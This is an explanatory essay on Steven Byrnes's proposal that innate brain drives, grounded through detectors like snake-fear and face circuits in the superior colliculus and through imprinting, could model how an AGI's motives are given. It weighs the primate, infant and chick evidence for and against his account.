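# Steven Byrnes on snake fear, face detection and imprinting as models for giving an AGI its drives

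## The problem Byrnes sets and his model of the brain

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher and former physicist who studies how the human brain produces motivations. He thinks engineers may one day build a brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence (an AI as broadly capable as a person) that learns and plans by principles similar to the human brain's. He wants to know how they could give it good motives. His main work on the question is an online series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he began in 2022 and has continued to revise. Its central thesis is that all human desires, including compassion and a sense of justice, come directly or indirectly from the brain's innate reward function, which scores some things as good and others as bad. A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, and its programmers could write anything they liked into it.

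Byrnes uses snakes, faces and mothers as examples of cases where evolution has already solved a version of the programmers' problem. Many people recoil from a snake, newborn babies turn towards faces, and a gosling follows its mother soon after hatching. These reactions are inborn, but the animal has to learn from experience most of what it will ever know about the thing it reacts to. Byrnes asks how the inborn reaction and the learned knowledge get connected.

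### An unlabelled model of the world

In 2019 Byrnes illustrated the problem with a child who feels cheated because Alice has two cookies and he has only one. The child's brain represents the fact that Alice has more as a pattern of firing neurons, which Byrnes calls pattern 7482943 to stress how arbitrary it is. The circuitry behind the child's indignation is innate and lies elsewhere in the brain. Nothing about the pattern marks it as unfair, and another child's brain would represent the same fact with a different pattern. The problem is to explain how the pattern comes to trigger the indignation. A programmer who wants an AI to pursue some goal in the world faces the same difficulty, because the goal has to refer to an unlabeled entry in a model that the AI built for itself.

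Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. The term comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how abstract symbols connect to the things they stand for, according to an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes asks the narrower question of how an inborn reaction gets attached to the right concept in a learned model.

In post 13 of the series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes rejects two quick answers to this puzzle. The genome cannot wire the relevant neurons to the relevant reaction, because the person acquired the concepts involved during life and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold them. A learning algorithm in the brain may work out the connection, but it needs an error signal, and this answer is incomplete without an account of where that signal comes from. Byrnes concedes that a critic could also argue that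 if nothing could solve the puzzle, the brain must not learn its concepts in the way he supposes.

The argument therefore depends on the premise that Byrnes calls learning from scratch. In post 2, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if it starts with random or empty contents, so that its first outputs help the animal no more than chance would, and becomes useful only through experience within one lifetime. A neural network with random initial weights is like this, and so is a blank flash drive. Byrnes holds that the genome still fixes the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns at each age, but not the content, so learning from scratch is different from the blank slate.

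Newborns ought to provide a test, since this view implies that anything useful a newborn does must come either from other parts of the brain or from learning in the womb. Byrnes thinks the test is difficult, because researchers still dispute whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and by three months a baby has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. He relies mainly on the similarity of tissue across the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. If much the same circuitry handles vision, language and planning, differences in what it learned are a natural explanation for its different abilities. This is an argument from plausibility, and a softer position is that a learning network starts with a few useful connections already set. Byrnes doubts that any part of the human brain works that way, but says it would change little for him. That seems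 right for this puzzle, since a few preset connections might give a newborn a head start on flinching but could hardly cover concepts like "debt" or "soy sauce".

### Two subsystems

In post 3, *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes uses this premise to divide the brain in two. He calls the parts that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem. They include the cortex, the hippocampus (important for memory), the striatum (a deep structure central to learning from reward), the amygdala and the cerebellum, and together they make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. He calls the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits are mostly genetically specified and work from birth.

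Byrnes describes the Steering Subsystem's job as "business logic", programmers' term for the part of a program that sets specific rules for specific situations, such as which forms a Californian taxpayer must attach. One such rule in the brain is "when cold, get goosebumps". Another is that when the body is undernourished, the subsystem produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls the sense of pain.

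The Steering Subsystem's most important role here is rewarding the cortex, which explains the word "steering". The same learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on which game's results it receives as reward. Byrnes thinks human and squirrel cortexes differ in roughly this way. Their learning machinery is similar, but the human brainstem rewards social standing, while the squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn (he admits that this is oversimplified). Each built-in component of the reward function is an innate drive, which makes something attractive or aversive in itself. Wanting to get out of debt, by contrast, is an explicit goal, which grows out of innate drives and learned knowledge together. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt.

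Byrnes acknowledges that his model resembles the triune brain theory of the 1960s and 1970s, known for the "lizard brain", but he calls that theory rubbish. It held that a reptilian core evolved first, then an emotional middle layer, then a rational neocortex. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. On his account, brains have had both a learner and a steering system since then, and both started simple and grew more elaborate.

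### Why the brain processes vision twice

Signals from the eye go both to the visual cortex, in the Learning Subsystem, and to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure in the Steering Subsystem. Taste and smell signals also go to both subsystems. Byrnes says he would build an AGI the same way, although the neuroscientist David Linden, in his book *Accidental Mind*, treats the duplication as a sign of evolution's clumsy engineering.

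Byrnes uses the example of a mouse to explain why the brain has both a superior colliculus and a visual cortex. A dark blob expanding in the upper part of a mouse's field of view is often a bird of prey coming down, so the mouse should run. For natural selection to build that reflex, the genome has to connect a detector for expanding dark blobs to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex can't supply the detector, because it may never learn to represent expanding dark blobs, and even if it does, nothing fixes beforehand which neurons will do so. The superior colliculus can, because its circuitry is there from the start. A learning system such as the visual cortex is still useful, because many useful patterns, such as the smell of one particular tree, are too specific for any inborn detector to have evolved.

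The mouse's response is well documented. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* describes the standard test, devised by Yilmaz and Meister, in which a computer screen shows a dark disc growing rapidly on a grey background and the mouse runs or freezes. A 2023 experiment, *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, tested whether the disc's position matters. The researchers gave mice a refuge and showed them a rapidly expanding black disc five times in a row, either on a monitor overhead or on one at the side. With the disc overhead, the mice fled to the refuge in 42 of 56 trials (75 per cent), typically within half a second. With the disc at the side, they fled in 36 of 68 trials (53 per cent), took about 1.8 seconds to do so and ran more slowly.

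A circuit for detecting birds should respond more to objects overhead, and this one does, though a disc at the side still made the mice run more often than not. Behaviour alone cannot show where in the brain the detector lies. Based on earlier circuit studies, *An ethologically relevant paradigm* says that the upper layers of the superior colliculus coordinate the response. In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* (2024), researchers removed the primary visual cortex from mice. The animals became worse at telling one environment from another, but their fear of heights was unaffected. The experiment did not test fear of birds, and the primary visual cortex is only the first stage of cortical vision, but the result shows that an inborn visual fear can survive without that area.

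Inborn fears can change with experience. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025), mice that saw the looming disc repeatedly without harm gradually stopped reacting, and the effect lasted. The fear returned quickly after an event such as a single pairing of the disc with a foot shock. A group of cells in the hippocampus was active during both the original and the relearned fear, but the mice needed those cells only for the relearned fear. Byrnes's model can accommodate these results because he accepts that steering circuits contain a few adjustable settings and expects learned fear to depend on the Learning Subsystem.

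### From a scuttling shape to the thought of a spider

The mouse reflex requires neither a concept of a bird nor communication between the superior colliculus and the cortex. Human fear requires more, since people get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, even though the detectors in their midbrain have nothing to detect. Byrnes has used this example since *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020), and he explains the mechanism more fully in a later article, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

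It begins with a crude detector. Something small and dark scuttles at the edge of vision, and a circuit in the midbrain responds to the blob and its motion. The detector has no grasp of what a spider is. A centipede will set it off, while an oddly shaped venomous spider that keeps still may not. When it fires, the Steering Subsystem speeds up the heart, makes the body flinch, and turns the eyes and head towards the movement. (How good the evidence is for such a detector in humans is a matter for the next section.)

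Turning towards the spider also draws attention to it, which Byrnes says helps the brain link the fright to the right thing. If the person was daydreaming about Taylor Swift and their attention didn't shift, the brain would link the fright to her. The shift interrupts the daydream, so the cortex is representing the spider when the learning happens.

Byrnes uses the name "Thought Assessor" for a trained predictor located mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Its input is the thought currently active in the cortex, and it sends the Steering Subsystem a prediction of one specific quantity. One Thought Assessor might predict a flinch, and another a sweet taste. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them. One of them estimates how good or bad the current thought is overall, which connects the model to reward and decisions.

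Each Thought Assessor learns from its own ground-truth signal, which is innate and arrives just after the event with the value the assessor should have reported. When the midbrain detects the spider and the body flinches, the "expect to flinch" assessor learns that it should have reported "yes" a moment earlier, and it strengthens its connections from whichever cortical neurons were active then. This signal carries more information than a reward, which indicates only whether things went well or badly and leaves the learner to find out by trial and error what it should have done.

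After some encounters, the prediction alone can trigger the reaction. When the person hears the word "spider", the cortical pattern for spiders becomes active, and the assessor outputs a strong "expect to flinch". Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem, having no evidence of its own either way, then acts on the prediction. He calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". The person's heart races even though there is no spider in sight. When the Steering Subsystem does have evidence, its own circuits override the prediction, and the override becomes the new ground truth. Exposure therapy fits the same scheme. If a frightened person stays near a spider for long enough and nothing happens, circuits in the brainstem eventually calm the body down, and the assessor receives a signal that its prediction was wrong.

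A toy calculation shows why this answers the puzzle about unlabelled patterns. The example is an illustration with invented numbers and is not Byrnes's own. Anna and Ben each have an "expect to flinch" assessor, whose output line runs to the same place in both brains because the genome put it there. In Anna's cortex the concept "spider" happens to be unit 17. In Ben's it is unit 402. Each unit has a connection to the assessor with a strength *w* that starts at 0. Whenever a spider sets off the midbrain detector, the ground-truth signal has the value 1, and the connection from the active unit moves halfway towards it:

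*w* (new) = *w* (old) + ½ × (1 − *w* (old))

| | Anna, unit 17 | Anna, unit 402 | Ben, unit 17 | Ben, unit 402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any spider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| After three | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |

From now on, when either of them thinks of a spider, the same innate line carries the value 0.875 to the Steering Subsystem, though different neurons drive it in each person. The genome had to supply a detector good enough to fire at the right moments, an output line with a fixed meaning, and a learning rule, but it didn't have to specify which neurons would drive the line. The calculation also shows where the scheme is fragile. If Anna's daydream, say unit 88, had been active at the first encounter instead of unit 17, the 0.5 would have gone to unit 88. One calm session with a spider, which sets the target to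 0, would lower her value from 0.875 to about 0.44.

### What Byrnes has changed

Byrnes took several attempts to arrive at this model. In his 2019 account of the cookie puzzle, he placed the innate reactions in the amygdala. He later added a note that wherever he had written "amygdala" he should have written "hypothalamus and brainstem". He now counts the amygdala as part of the Learning Subsystem, where it contains some of the Thought Assessors.

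He has also twice replaced his explanation of how the cortex learns to set off a reaction by itself. He first thought that the cortex learns to expect stress hormones at the sight of a spider, and that this expectation is enough to release them. He dropped this idea within *Inner alignment in the brain* because the cortex could predict the hormones without causing them, just as a person who expects someone else to lift her limp arm predicts the movement without lifting the arm herself. He then suggested that the brain rewards the cortex with dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning, whenever a reaction is already under way by the time the midbrain calls for it. He marked that explanation as wrong too in June 2021.

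His third explanation, from which the current one developed, appeared the same year in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. It proposed circuits that learn from correction instead of reward, such as one in the amygdala that learns to fire whenever it is time to flinch. In January 2023 he added a warning that this article, too, has important errors, mostly about which brain structures do what. Since 2021 he has kept the idea of dedicated predictors with their own innate teaching signals but repeatedly revised the anatomy. Byrnes now describes the innate detectors and the predictors as "rock-solid" in his own mind. The sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details", which is the safer description given how often the details have changed.

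## Fear of snakes and spiders, and what the superior colliculus detects

Byrnes's account of fear requires a detector that works before the animal has learned anything about the thing it fears. Researchers have looked for such a detector mostly by studying reactions to snakes, and their work mixes three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that primates notice snakes without having learned to. The second is that they are born afraid of snakes, not just alert to them. The third is that the detector is in the superior colliculus and receives visual input from the eye without relying on the cortex.

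Byrnes took a position on all three in an online exchange with Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain. He thinks there is good behavioural evidence that monkeys react innately to slithering snakes. He first described the reaction as fear, then conceded in a footnote that monkeys seem to be innately "aroused", in the psychologist's sense of alert and keyed up, and that this arousal readily turns into fear as they learn. He was more definite about the anatomy, placing the detector in the colliculus and expecting its visual information to bypass the cortex altogether.

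### Byrnes's argument by elimination

Byrnes admitted that the papers on snakes and the colliculus are a mess. Much of his confidence came from ruling out the visual cortex, as he also did for the mouse's bird detector. He compared a cortex that learns from scratch to an artificial image-recognition network with twelve layers and random initial weights. Nobody could tell from the activity in its tenth layer whether a picture contains a person, because each unit's role depends on training that has not happened yet. He concluded that some other part of the brain must detect snakes, and the colliculus was the only candidate he saw.

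Cannell, by contrast, thought the primate colliculus mostly chooses where the eyes jump next, using signals that come largely from the primary visual cortex. He thought the frontal cortex overrides it when a person decides to look elsewhere. Byrnes replied that much of the literature covers eye movements because they are easy to study and medically useful, and that this doesn't make them the colliculus's main job.

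Cannell still agreed with Byrnes that the colliculus is a sensible place for crude detectors that draw an infant's eyes to important things. He thought such detectors would have to be very simple, close to a weighted sum of the visual input, and that recognising something as complex as an attractive body would need signals from higher visual cortex. He also asked why the crude detector could not sit in the amygdala, beside the circuit that learns from it. Byrnes answered that visual signals pass through at least one stage of locally random wiring before they reach the amygdala. A learning circuit can cope with that because it learns what each input means, but a fixed detector can't because it has no adjustable settings.

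The colliculus also receives signals from the visual cortex. Byrnes wrote that this had confused him for a while, but he had come to think that these signals play no part in how the colliculus detects faces and snakes. A laboratory at the US National Eye Institute has since tested this idea with faces.

### Monkeys with no experience of snakes

In the 1980s, Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues studied laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that were not afraid of snakes. Most of these monkeys acquired an intense fear of snakes after a few sessions of watching a wild-reared monkey react fearfully to one. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989), Cook and Mineka tested whether monkeys would learn to fear any object this way. They edited videotapes so that the same monkey, showing the same fear, appeared to be reacting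 to a toy snake on some tapes and to artificial flowers on others.

Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched either snake tapes or flower tapes over 12 sessions. In tests before and after, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or some flowers to get a treat. The monkeys that had watched the snake tapes became afraid of toy snakes, but those that had watched the flower tapes did not become afraid of flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. When the same videotaped objects signalled food, monkeys learned about flowers roughly as fast as about snakes, so the flowers were not simply hard to learn about.

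*Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates* (Setogawa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Weiss and colleagues that monkeys that have never seen a snake still tend to avoid snake models. But *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* (Coss and Charles, 2021) reports that captive-born pig-tailed macaques distinguished a snake model from a lizard model only by "mild caution".

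Both findings can be true because a monkey can be wary of a snake without being afraid enough to give up food. A monkey that hesitates and then reaches over the toy snake is scored as unafraid in Cook and Mineka's test. Seeing a frightened companion then turns the wariness into fear. Some inborn response to snakes seems necessary to explain why the snake tapes worked and the flower tapes did not, but the fear is not complete at birth, since the monkeys needed the tapes to acquire it.

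Some observations suggest a stronger inborn reaction. Coss and Charles describe captive-born rhesus monkeys that gave vigorous alarm calls at a realistic model python outside their enclosure, although smaller snake models at the same facility only made them stand up and look. *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* (2019) mentions month-old white-faced capuchins that call in alarm at live snakes. But a captive-born monkey may have met a snake, or watched another monkey that had, and a month-old capuchin may already have learned something from its group.

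Human infants also react to snakes before they openly fear them. Coss and Charles cite an experiment in which six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of snakes and spiders than at flowers and fish. Wider pupils are a sign of arousal, which can accompany interest as well as fear. Children usually don't show open fear of live snakes until after their second year.

### Attention or fear

In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (2001), Öhman and Mineka proposed that primates have an evolved "fear module", centred on the amygdala, that responds automatically to ancient dangers, lets primates quickly learn to fear them and is hard to overrule by conscious thought. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer reply in *Sinking In* (2020) that natural selection changed what primates attend to, but not how they learn fear. They argue that snakes capture attention without any learning, and that people then learn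 to fear them in the same way as anything else.

They base this mainly on experiments in which volunteers see pictures followed by electric shocks. If people had special machinery for learning to fear snakes, they should learn faster from snake pictures than from flower pictures, and the fear should fade more slowly once the shocks stop. Heyes and colleagues report that researchers have rarely found faster learning. Slower fading looked more promising at first, but a systematic review found that most of the positive results came from one laboratory and that a large majority of all studies found no difference.

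An experiment by Lovibond and colleagues tried to separate attention from learning. Volunteers first saw single pictures and learned which ones predicted a shock. They then saw pairs in which one picture had predicted a shock and the other had not. Some pairs included a snake or another ancient danger, such as a snake with a mushroom, and others did not, such as a mountain with a flower. The snake pair produced a stronger reaction whether the snake or the mushroom had predicted the shock. If people were especially good at learning to fear snakes, the reaction should have been stronger only when the snake had predicted the shock.

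The snake therefore added something to the reaction that did not depend on what the person had learned about it. Heyes and colleagues conclude that it added attention, but it might equally have added a little inborn alarm, because the two could not be told apart with this design. Their evidence from infants is more direct. Between six and nine months, babies' hearts slow more when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, and a slowing heart is a sign of attention.

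Cook and Mineka's results with monkeys are harder to explain by attention alone. If toy snakes simply attracted more attention than flowers, they should also have been better signals for food, but they were not. Perhaps the prospect of food made the monkeys attend closely to both. But the result is also consistent with a special link between snakes and danger, at least in rhesus monkeys.

The dispute affects Byrnes's model because the detector in his spider example both turns the eyes and sets off the flinch that trains the Thought Assessor. A detector that only turned the eyes would not train the assessor until something else frightened the animal. In Cook and Mineka's experiment, the frightened monkey on the tape could have scared the monkeys watching it. Byrnes's concession about arousal moves him towards the view that the inborn detector picks out the snake and much of the fear comes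 from elsewhere.

### Weaker evidence for spiders

Byrnes explains his mechanism with a spider, but the evidence for an inborn reaction to spiders is weaker than for snakes. Soares, Maior and colleagues point out in *Fast Detector/First Responder* (2017) that non-human primates do not fear spiders and sometimes eat them. Any inborn human fear of spiders must therefore have evolved much more recently than a fear of snakes. Many experiments on people also group spiders and snakes together as ancient threats, so they provide little evidence about spiders alone. When researchers separate the two, people detect snakes more readily.

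The infants' wider pupils are some evidence that spiders matter to people early in life. But there is no spider equivalent of Cook and Mineka's experiments, and the monkey brain recordings relevant to the colliculus used snakes and faces.

### Neurons that respond to snakes and faces

Proponents of a fast route around the visual cortex think it runs from the eye to the colliculus, then to the pulvinar, and on to the amygdala. The pulvinar is a large nucleus in the thalamus, the brain's central relay station. A group at the University of Toyama recorded from pulvinar neurons in two Japanese macaques while they looked at photographs of snakes, monkey faces and monkey hands, and at simple shapes. Many neurons responded more strongly and quickly to the snakes than to anything else. Setogawa and colleagues, from the group, put the average delay at about 55 milliseconds. Blurred snakes produced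 about as strong a response as sharp ones, while pictures that kept only the fine detail produced a much weaker one, as one would expect if a crude detector were involved.

Le, Isbell and colleagues then tested whether posture matters in *Monkey Pulvinar Neurons Fire Differentially to Snake Postures* (2014). They showed two macaques three photographs of vipers about to strike and three of vipers at rest. Of 78 pulvinar neurons, 45 responded more to the striking snakes, 24 responded more to the resting ones and 9 showed no difference.

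The group acknowledges a weakness in these results in *Snakes elicit earlier, and monkey faces, later, gamma oscillations in macaque pulvinar* (2016). The snake photographs in the first experiment differed from the other pictures in colour and in their mix of coarse and fine detail, so the neurons could have been responding to those differences rather than to snakes. They answer that scrambling the snake photographs greatly reduced the response. That makes a simple preference for certain colours unlikely, but it does not rule out a preference for some other property of the intact pictures, such as long smooth curves.

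The main recordings from the colliculus itself used faces. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) reports 216 neurons that responded to pictures. They responded soonest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, a simple pattern that also attracts newborn babies. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020) used line drawings with the same eyes, eyebrows and mouth arranged either as a face or at random. The 146 neurons tested responded more strongly and quickly to the faces, even when the faces were upside down. The researchers infer that the colliculus contains a broadly tuned face template. But the monkeys were adults that had seen faces all their lives and had trained on the task for months, so the recordings cannot show that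 the template is innate.

Damage to the colliculus changes how monkeys behave. Le and colleagues' 2014 paper on snake postures describes an experiment in which monkeys with damage to the colliculus on both sides readily approached food in the middle of a coiled model snake, while monkeys that had undergone sham surgery avoided it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which damage to the colliculus in infant monkeys reduced their social behaviour. By contrast, Soares and colleagues report that activating the deep layers of the colliculus makes macaques cower and try to escape.

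The colliculus is therefore involved in defence, and a monkey without one behaves as if a snake did not matter. But a monkey might also fail to react to a snake because it orients poorly. None of these experiments shows where the colliculus gets its visual information.

### Where the colliculus gets its picture

Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) addressed this directly in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, which *Neuron* published in 2024. They recorded from 222 neurons in two adult macaques that kept their eyes on a central point while pictures appeared to one side. The 150 pictures showed faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, or manufactured objects, with 30 of each. The researchers matched the five groups for contrast, size and mix of coarse and fine detail, a control the snake experiments lacked.

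The neurons began to respond about 40 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and a preference for faces emerged within 50. At 60 milliseconds, about half the neurons responded differently to different categories, and almost all of these preferred faces. A computer program could use the neurons' activity at that moment to tell faces from other things with 80 per cent accuracy. The object- and face-selective regions of the temporal cortex typically take 80 to 100 milliseconds to distinguish categories, so the colliculus cannot get its early preference from them.

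To find the source, the researchers used a drug to temporarily silence neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay that carries signals from the eye to the primary visual cortex. The drug does not affect the fibres that run directly from the eye to the colliculus, so a face preference carried by those fibres should have survived. In the 114 colliculus neurons they tested, the response to pictures of every kind largely disappeared, and so did the preference for faces. The signals probably reach the colliculus through the primary visual cortex. Byrnes had suggested that some go there straight from the geniculate, but anatomists know of no such connection in primates.

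Another possible explanation was that, without its usual input from the cortex, the colliculus had become too sluggish to respond to signals still arriving from the eye. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, tested this by also measuring the bursts of firing that accompany eye movements. They tried silencing the colliculus on the opposite side, in case it was suppressing the one they were recording from. In further sessions, they silenced part of the primary visual cortex instead.

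| Silenced area | Activity in the colliculus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geniculate | Response to pictures, 115 neurons | Fell by 98 per cent, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes a second |
| Geniculate | Bursts with eye movements, 32 neurons | No significant change overall |
| Geniculate and opposite colliculus | Response to pictures, 31 neurons | Still absent |
| Primary visual cortex, picture wholly inside the blind area | Response to pictures | Fell by 95 per cent |
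| Primary visual cortex, picture partly inside | Response to pictures | Fell by 78 per cent |
| Primary visual cortex, picture barely inside | Response to pictures | Fell by 11 per cent, not significant |

The neurons could still fire vigorously, so a reduced ability to fire does not explain the lost response. The response also disappeared in the uppermost layers, where the fibres from the eye end, and tissue from one of the animals confirmed that these fibres were intact. Responses to moving, flickering and looming patterns, which should suit the direct route best, were preserved no better than responses to still ones. Fifteen of the 115 neurons kept a weak response, on average more than 90 per cent smaller than before. Katz and colleagues could not tell whether it came from the direct fibres or from incomplete silencing.

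The two papers come from one laboratory and report very similar numbers of neurons and the same rates of failed eye movements, so they may share recordings and should not count as fully independent. They are still strong evidence that the direct route does not drive the colliculus in awake adult macaques. Neither paper used pictures of snakes, but with almost all visual firing gone, a snake detector in the colliculus would have very little visual signal to use. Byrnes's view that signals from the cortex play no part in detecting faces is wrong for these animals, and it is probably wrong for detecting snakes too.

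The result also undermines the argument from speed. Signals that favour faces can reach the colliculus through the visual cortex within 50 milliseconds, so a 55-millisecond response to snakes in the pulvinar is no evidence of a shortcut. Setogawa and colleagues acknowledge that Yu and colleagues' finding suggests the cortex contributes, and they call for more experiments. The result casts less doubt on the evidence from mice fleeing a looming disc, because most of the nerve cells that carry signals out of a mouse's eye connect to the colliculus, compared with only about 5 to 10 per cent in macaques.

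Byrnes's argument by elimination wrongly treated the cortex and the colliculus as alternatives, when the detector may be a circuit that uses both. Yu and colleagues built a simple computer model of the primary visual cortex, in which each unit responds to an edge of a certain size and angle at a certain place. A weighted sum of the units' outputs could tell faces from other pictures with about 80 per cent accuracy. Such a weighted sum is close to the simple kind of detector that Cannell thought the colliculus could support.

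The genome might set such weights in advance. The primary visual cortex is laid out as a map of the visual field, so it is far easier to predict what its neurons will respond to than what units in the tenth layer of an untrained network will respond to. If the genome does set the weights, Byrnes would have to accept that an innate detector can rely on a part of the brain he counts as learning from scratch. But the weights could also come from experience. The model learned its weights by training on labelled pictures, and the monkeys had been looking at faces for years.

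The direct route may also matter more at other times of life. Katz and colleagues suggest that the fibres from the eye may help lay out the colliculus's map of the visual field during development, or may adjust its responses without driving them. They also note that the colliculus responds to visual stimuli in monkeys with long-standing damage to the primary visual cortex, so the balance between the routes could shift over weeks or months. A newborn, whose visual cortex is still immature, might depend on the direct route in a way an adult does not. Silencing the geniculate in newborn monkeys while recording from the colliculus would test this.

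## Faces and imprinting

Newborn babies are better subjects than adult monkeys for finding out which responses to faces are inborn. Newly hatched chicks are better still, because an experimenter can hatch them in the dark and choose the first thing they see. Chicks also show filial imprinting, in which some young birds become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life, normally the mother. Work on imprinting led to an influential theory of how babies come to recognise faces, and Byrnes has drawn on that theory since 2019.

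### From chicks to babies

Gabriel Horn's group wanted to find where a chick's brain stores what it learns by imprinting. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes the method. The researchers hatch chicks in the dark, show each one a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder lit from inside, and later let it choose between the two. An imprinted chick moves toward the one it has already seen. With these objects, 15 minutes of exposure produces a preference that lasts at least two days. The group found that chicks that learned more made more RNA in a small part of the forebrain, now called the IMM (intermediate and medial mesopallium). Chicks that lost the IMM on both sides of the brain before training did not imprint.

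*Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reports an exception in the lesion experiments. Damage to the IMM wiped out a preference for a box or cylinder, but only weakened a preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. Something outside the IMM was drawing chicks to the fowl.

Mark Johnson, working with Horn and others, showed that this attraction did not depend on having seen the fowl before. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) summarises the experiments. In one, experimenters trained some chicks on a red box and others on the fowl, and a day later both groups preferred the fowl. In another, the fowl's head on a rotating box attracted chicks as much as the whole bird did, while a box covered in scraps of its skin and feathers attracted them less than the intact bird did. A stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat,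 which is a predator, each attracted chicks as much as the fowl did.

A toxin that depletes noradrenaline, one of the brain's chemical messengers, impairs imprinting, which is learned, but leaves the unlearned attraction to the fowl in place. Chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator don't develop that attraction, but a little handling is enough to trigger it.

Johnson and John Morton applied the same division to human babies. An inborn detector below the cortex, which they called Conspec, turns a newborn towards anything like a face. Its template is roughly three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval. A second system, Conlern, then learns what real faces look like and how to tell individuals apart. Conspec can be crude because most of the face-like things near a newborn are faces.

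In Johnson and Morton's two-process theory, the detector only has to make the baby look at faces, and the cortex can then learn from what the baby sees. In Byrnes's model, the detector must also send the teaching signal that trains a Thought Assessor. Evidence that newborns look at faces supports the existence of a detector but doesn't show whether it sends this signal.

### What newborns prefer

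In 1991 Johnson and colleagues slowly moved a schematic face in front of babies in their first hour of life. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow it than to follow patterns made from the same features. Rosa Salva and colleagues note that these patterns had the features upside down or in unnatural places but were still symmetrical, so a preference for symmetry cannot explain the result.

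*Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) reports that babies' preference for simple, still face patterns fades over the first few months. By five months, they are more interested in moving faces with finer detail. This is what we would expect if a learned system takes over from a crude one.

Newborns prefer a face-like pattern only if its light and dark areas are the right way round. Some psychologists suspect that newborns just like patterns with more in the top half, and newborns did prefer such patterns in one experiment, but this would not explain why the arrangement of light and dark matters. Newborns also prefer the face-like pattern only when it appears towards the outer side of an eye's field of view. Researchers take this as a sign that the colliculus is responsible, so Byrnes's choice of location has more support in newborns than in adult monkeys.

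Even a baby less than an hour old has usually seen a face, so a newborn's preference for faces could be learned. Rosa Salva and colleagues therefore showed the same two pictures to newborns and to newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face. One was a human face and the other was visual noise with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. The babies looked longer at the face, and the chicks approached it and stood near it. The chicks' response makes early learning an unlikely explanation for the preference, at least in birds.

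### Monkeys raised without faces

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, studied the learned part of the process. They raised three macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The macaques had toys, furry surrogate mothers and daily play, and they later joined normal social groups.

Macaques normally develop "face patches", areas of the temporal cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. These are absent at birth and emerge over the first five or six months. On brain scans, the face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face patches. Their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places, and the hand area was larger than in normally raised monkeys, at 311 voxels (the small cubes in which a scanner measures activity) against 202. *A Whole-Brain Topographic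 Ontology* reports that when the monkeys later saw faces, their face areas never became as strong as normal.

The scans fit Byrnes's view of the cortex well, since the monkeys raised without seeing faces developed areas for the things they had seen but not for faces. The monkeys' behaviour fits his face detector badly, because normally raised monkeys looked at faces more than at other things even before their face patches appeared, but the deprived monkeys showed no such preference. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate.

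Other evidence suggests that monkeys have an inborn face detector. Rosa Salva and colleagues cite an experiment in which Japanese macaques with no experience of faces preferred both human and monkey faces to objects. Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue that a long time without faces may have disrupted a system present at birth. They see the normal monkeys' early interest in faces as a sign of an inborn detector that comes before the patches. Arcaro's group has since accepted that structures below the cortex may drive early face-looking, though it still rejects a built-in face template. Tests on monkeys in their first days would be more informative than either deprivation experiment, because an inborn preference would not have had time to disappear.

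### Byrnes's gosling

Byrnes uses imprinting in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* as an exercise in applying his model. He supposes that a baby goose has a Thought Assessor called MOMMY, which the genome has connected to visual inputs. During a critical period 13 to 16 hours after hatching, the optic tectum (the bird's version of the superior colliculus) scans for anything that roughly resembles a mother. Its criteria are loose, since goslings will imprint on boots and boxes. When it detects a match, it sends a ground-truth signal, and MOMMY learns to respond strongly to whatever is in view.

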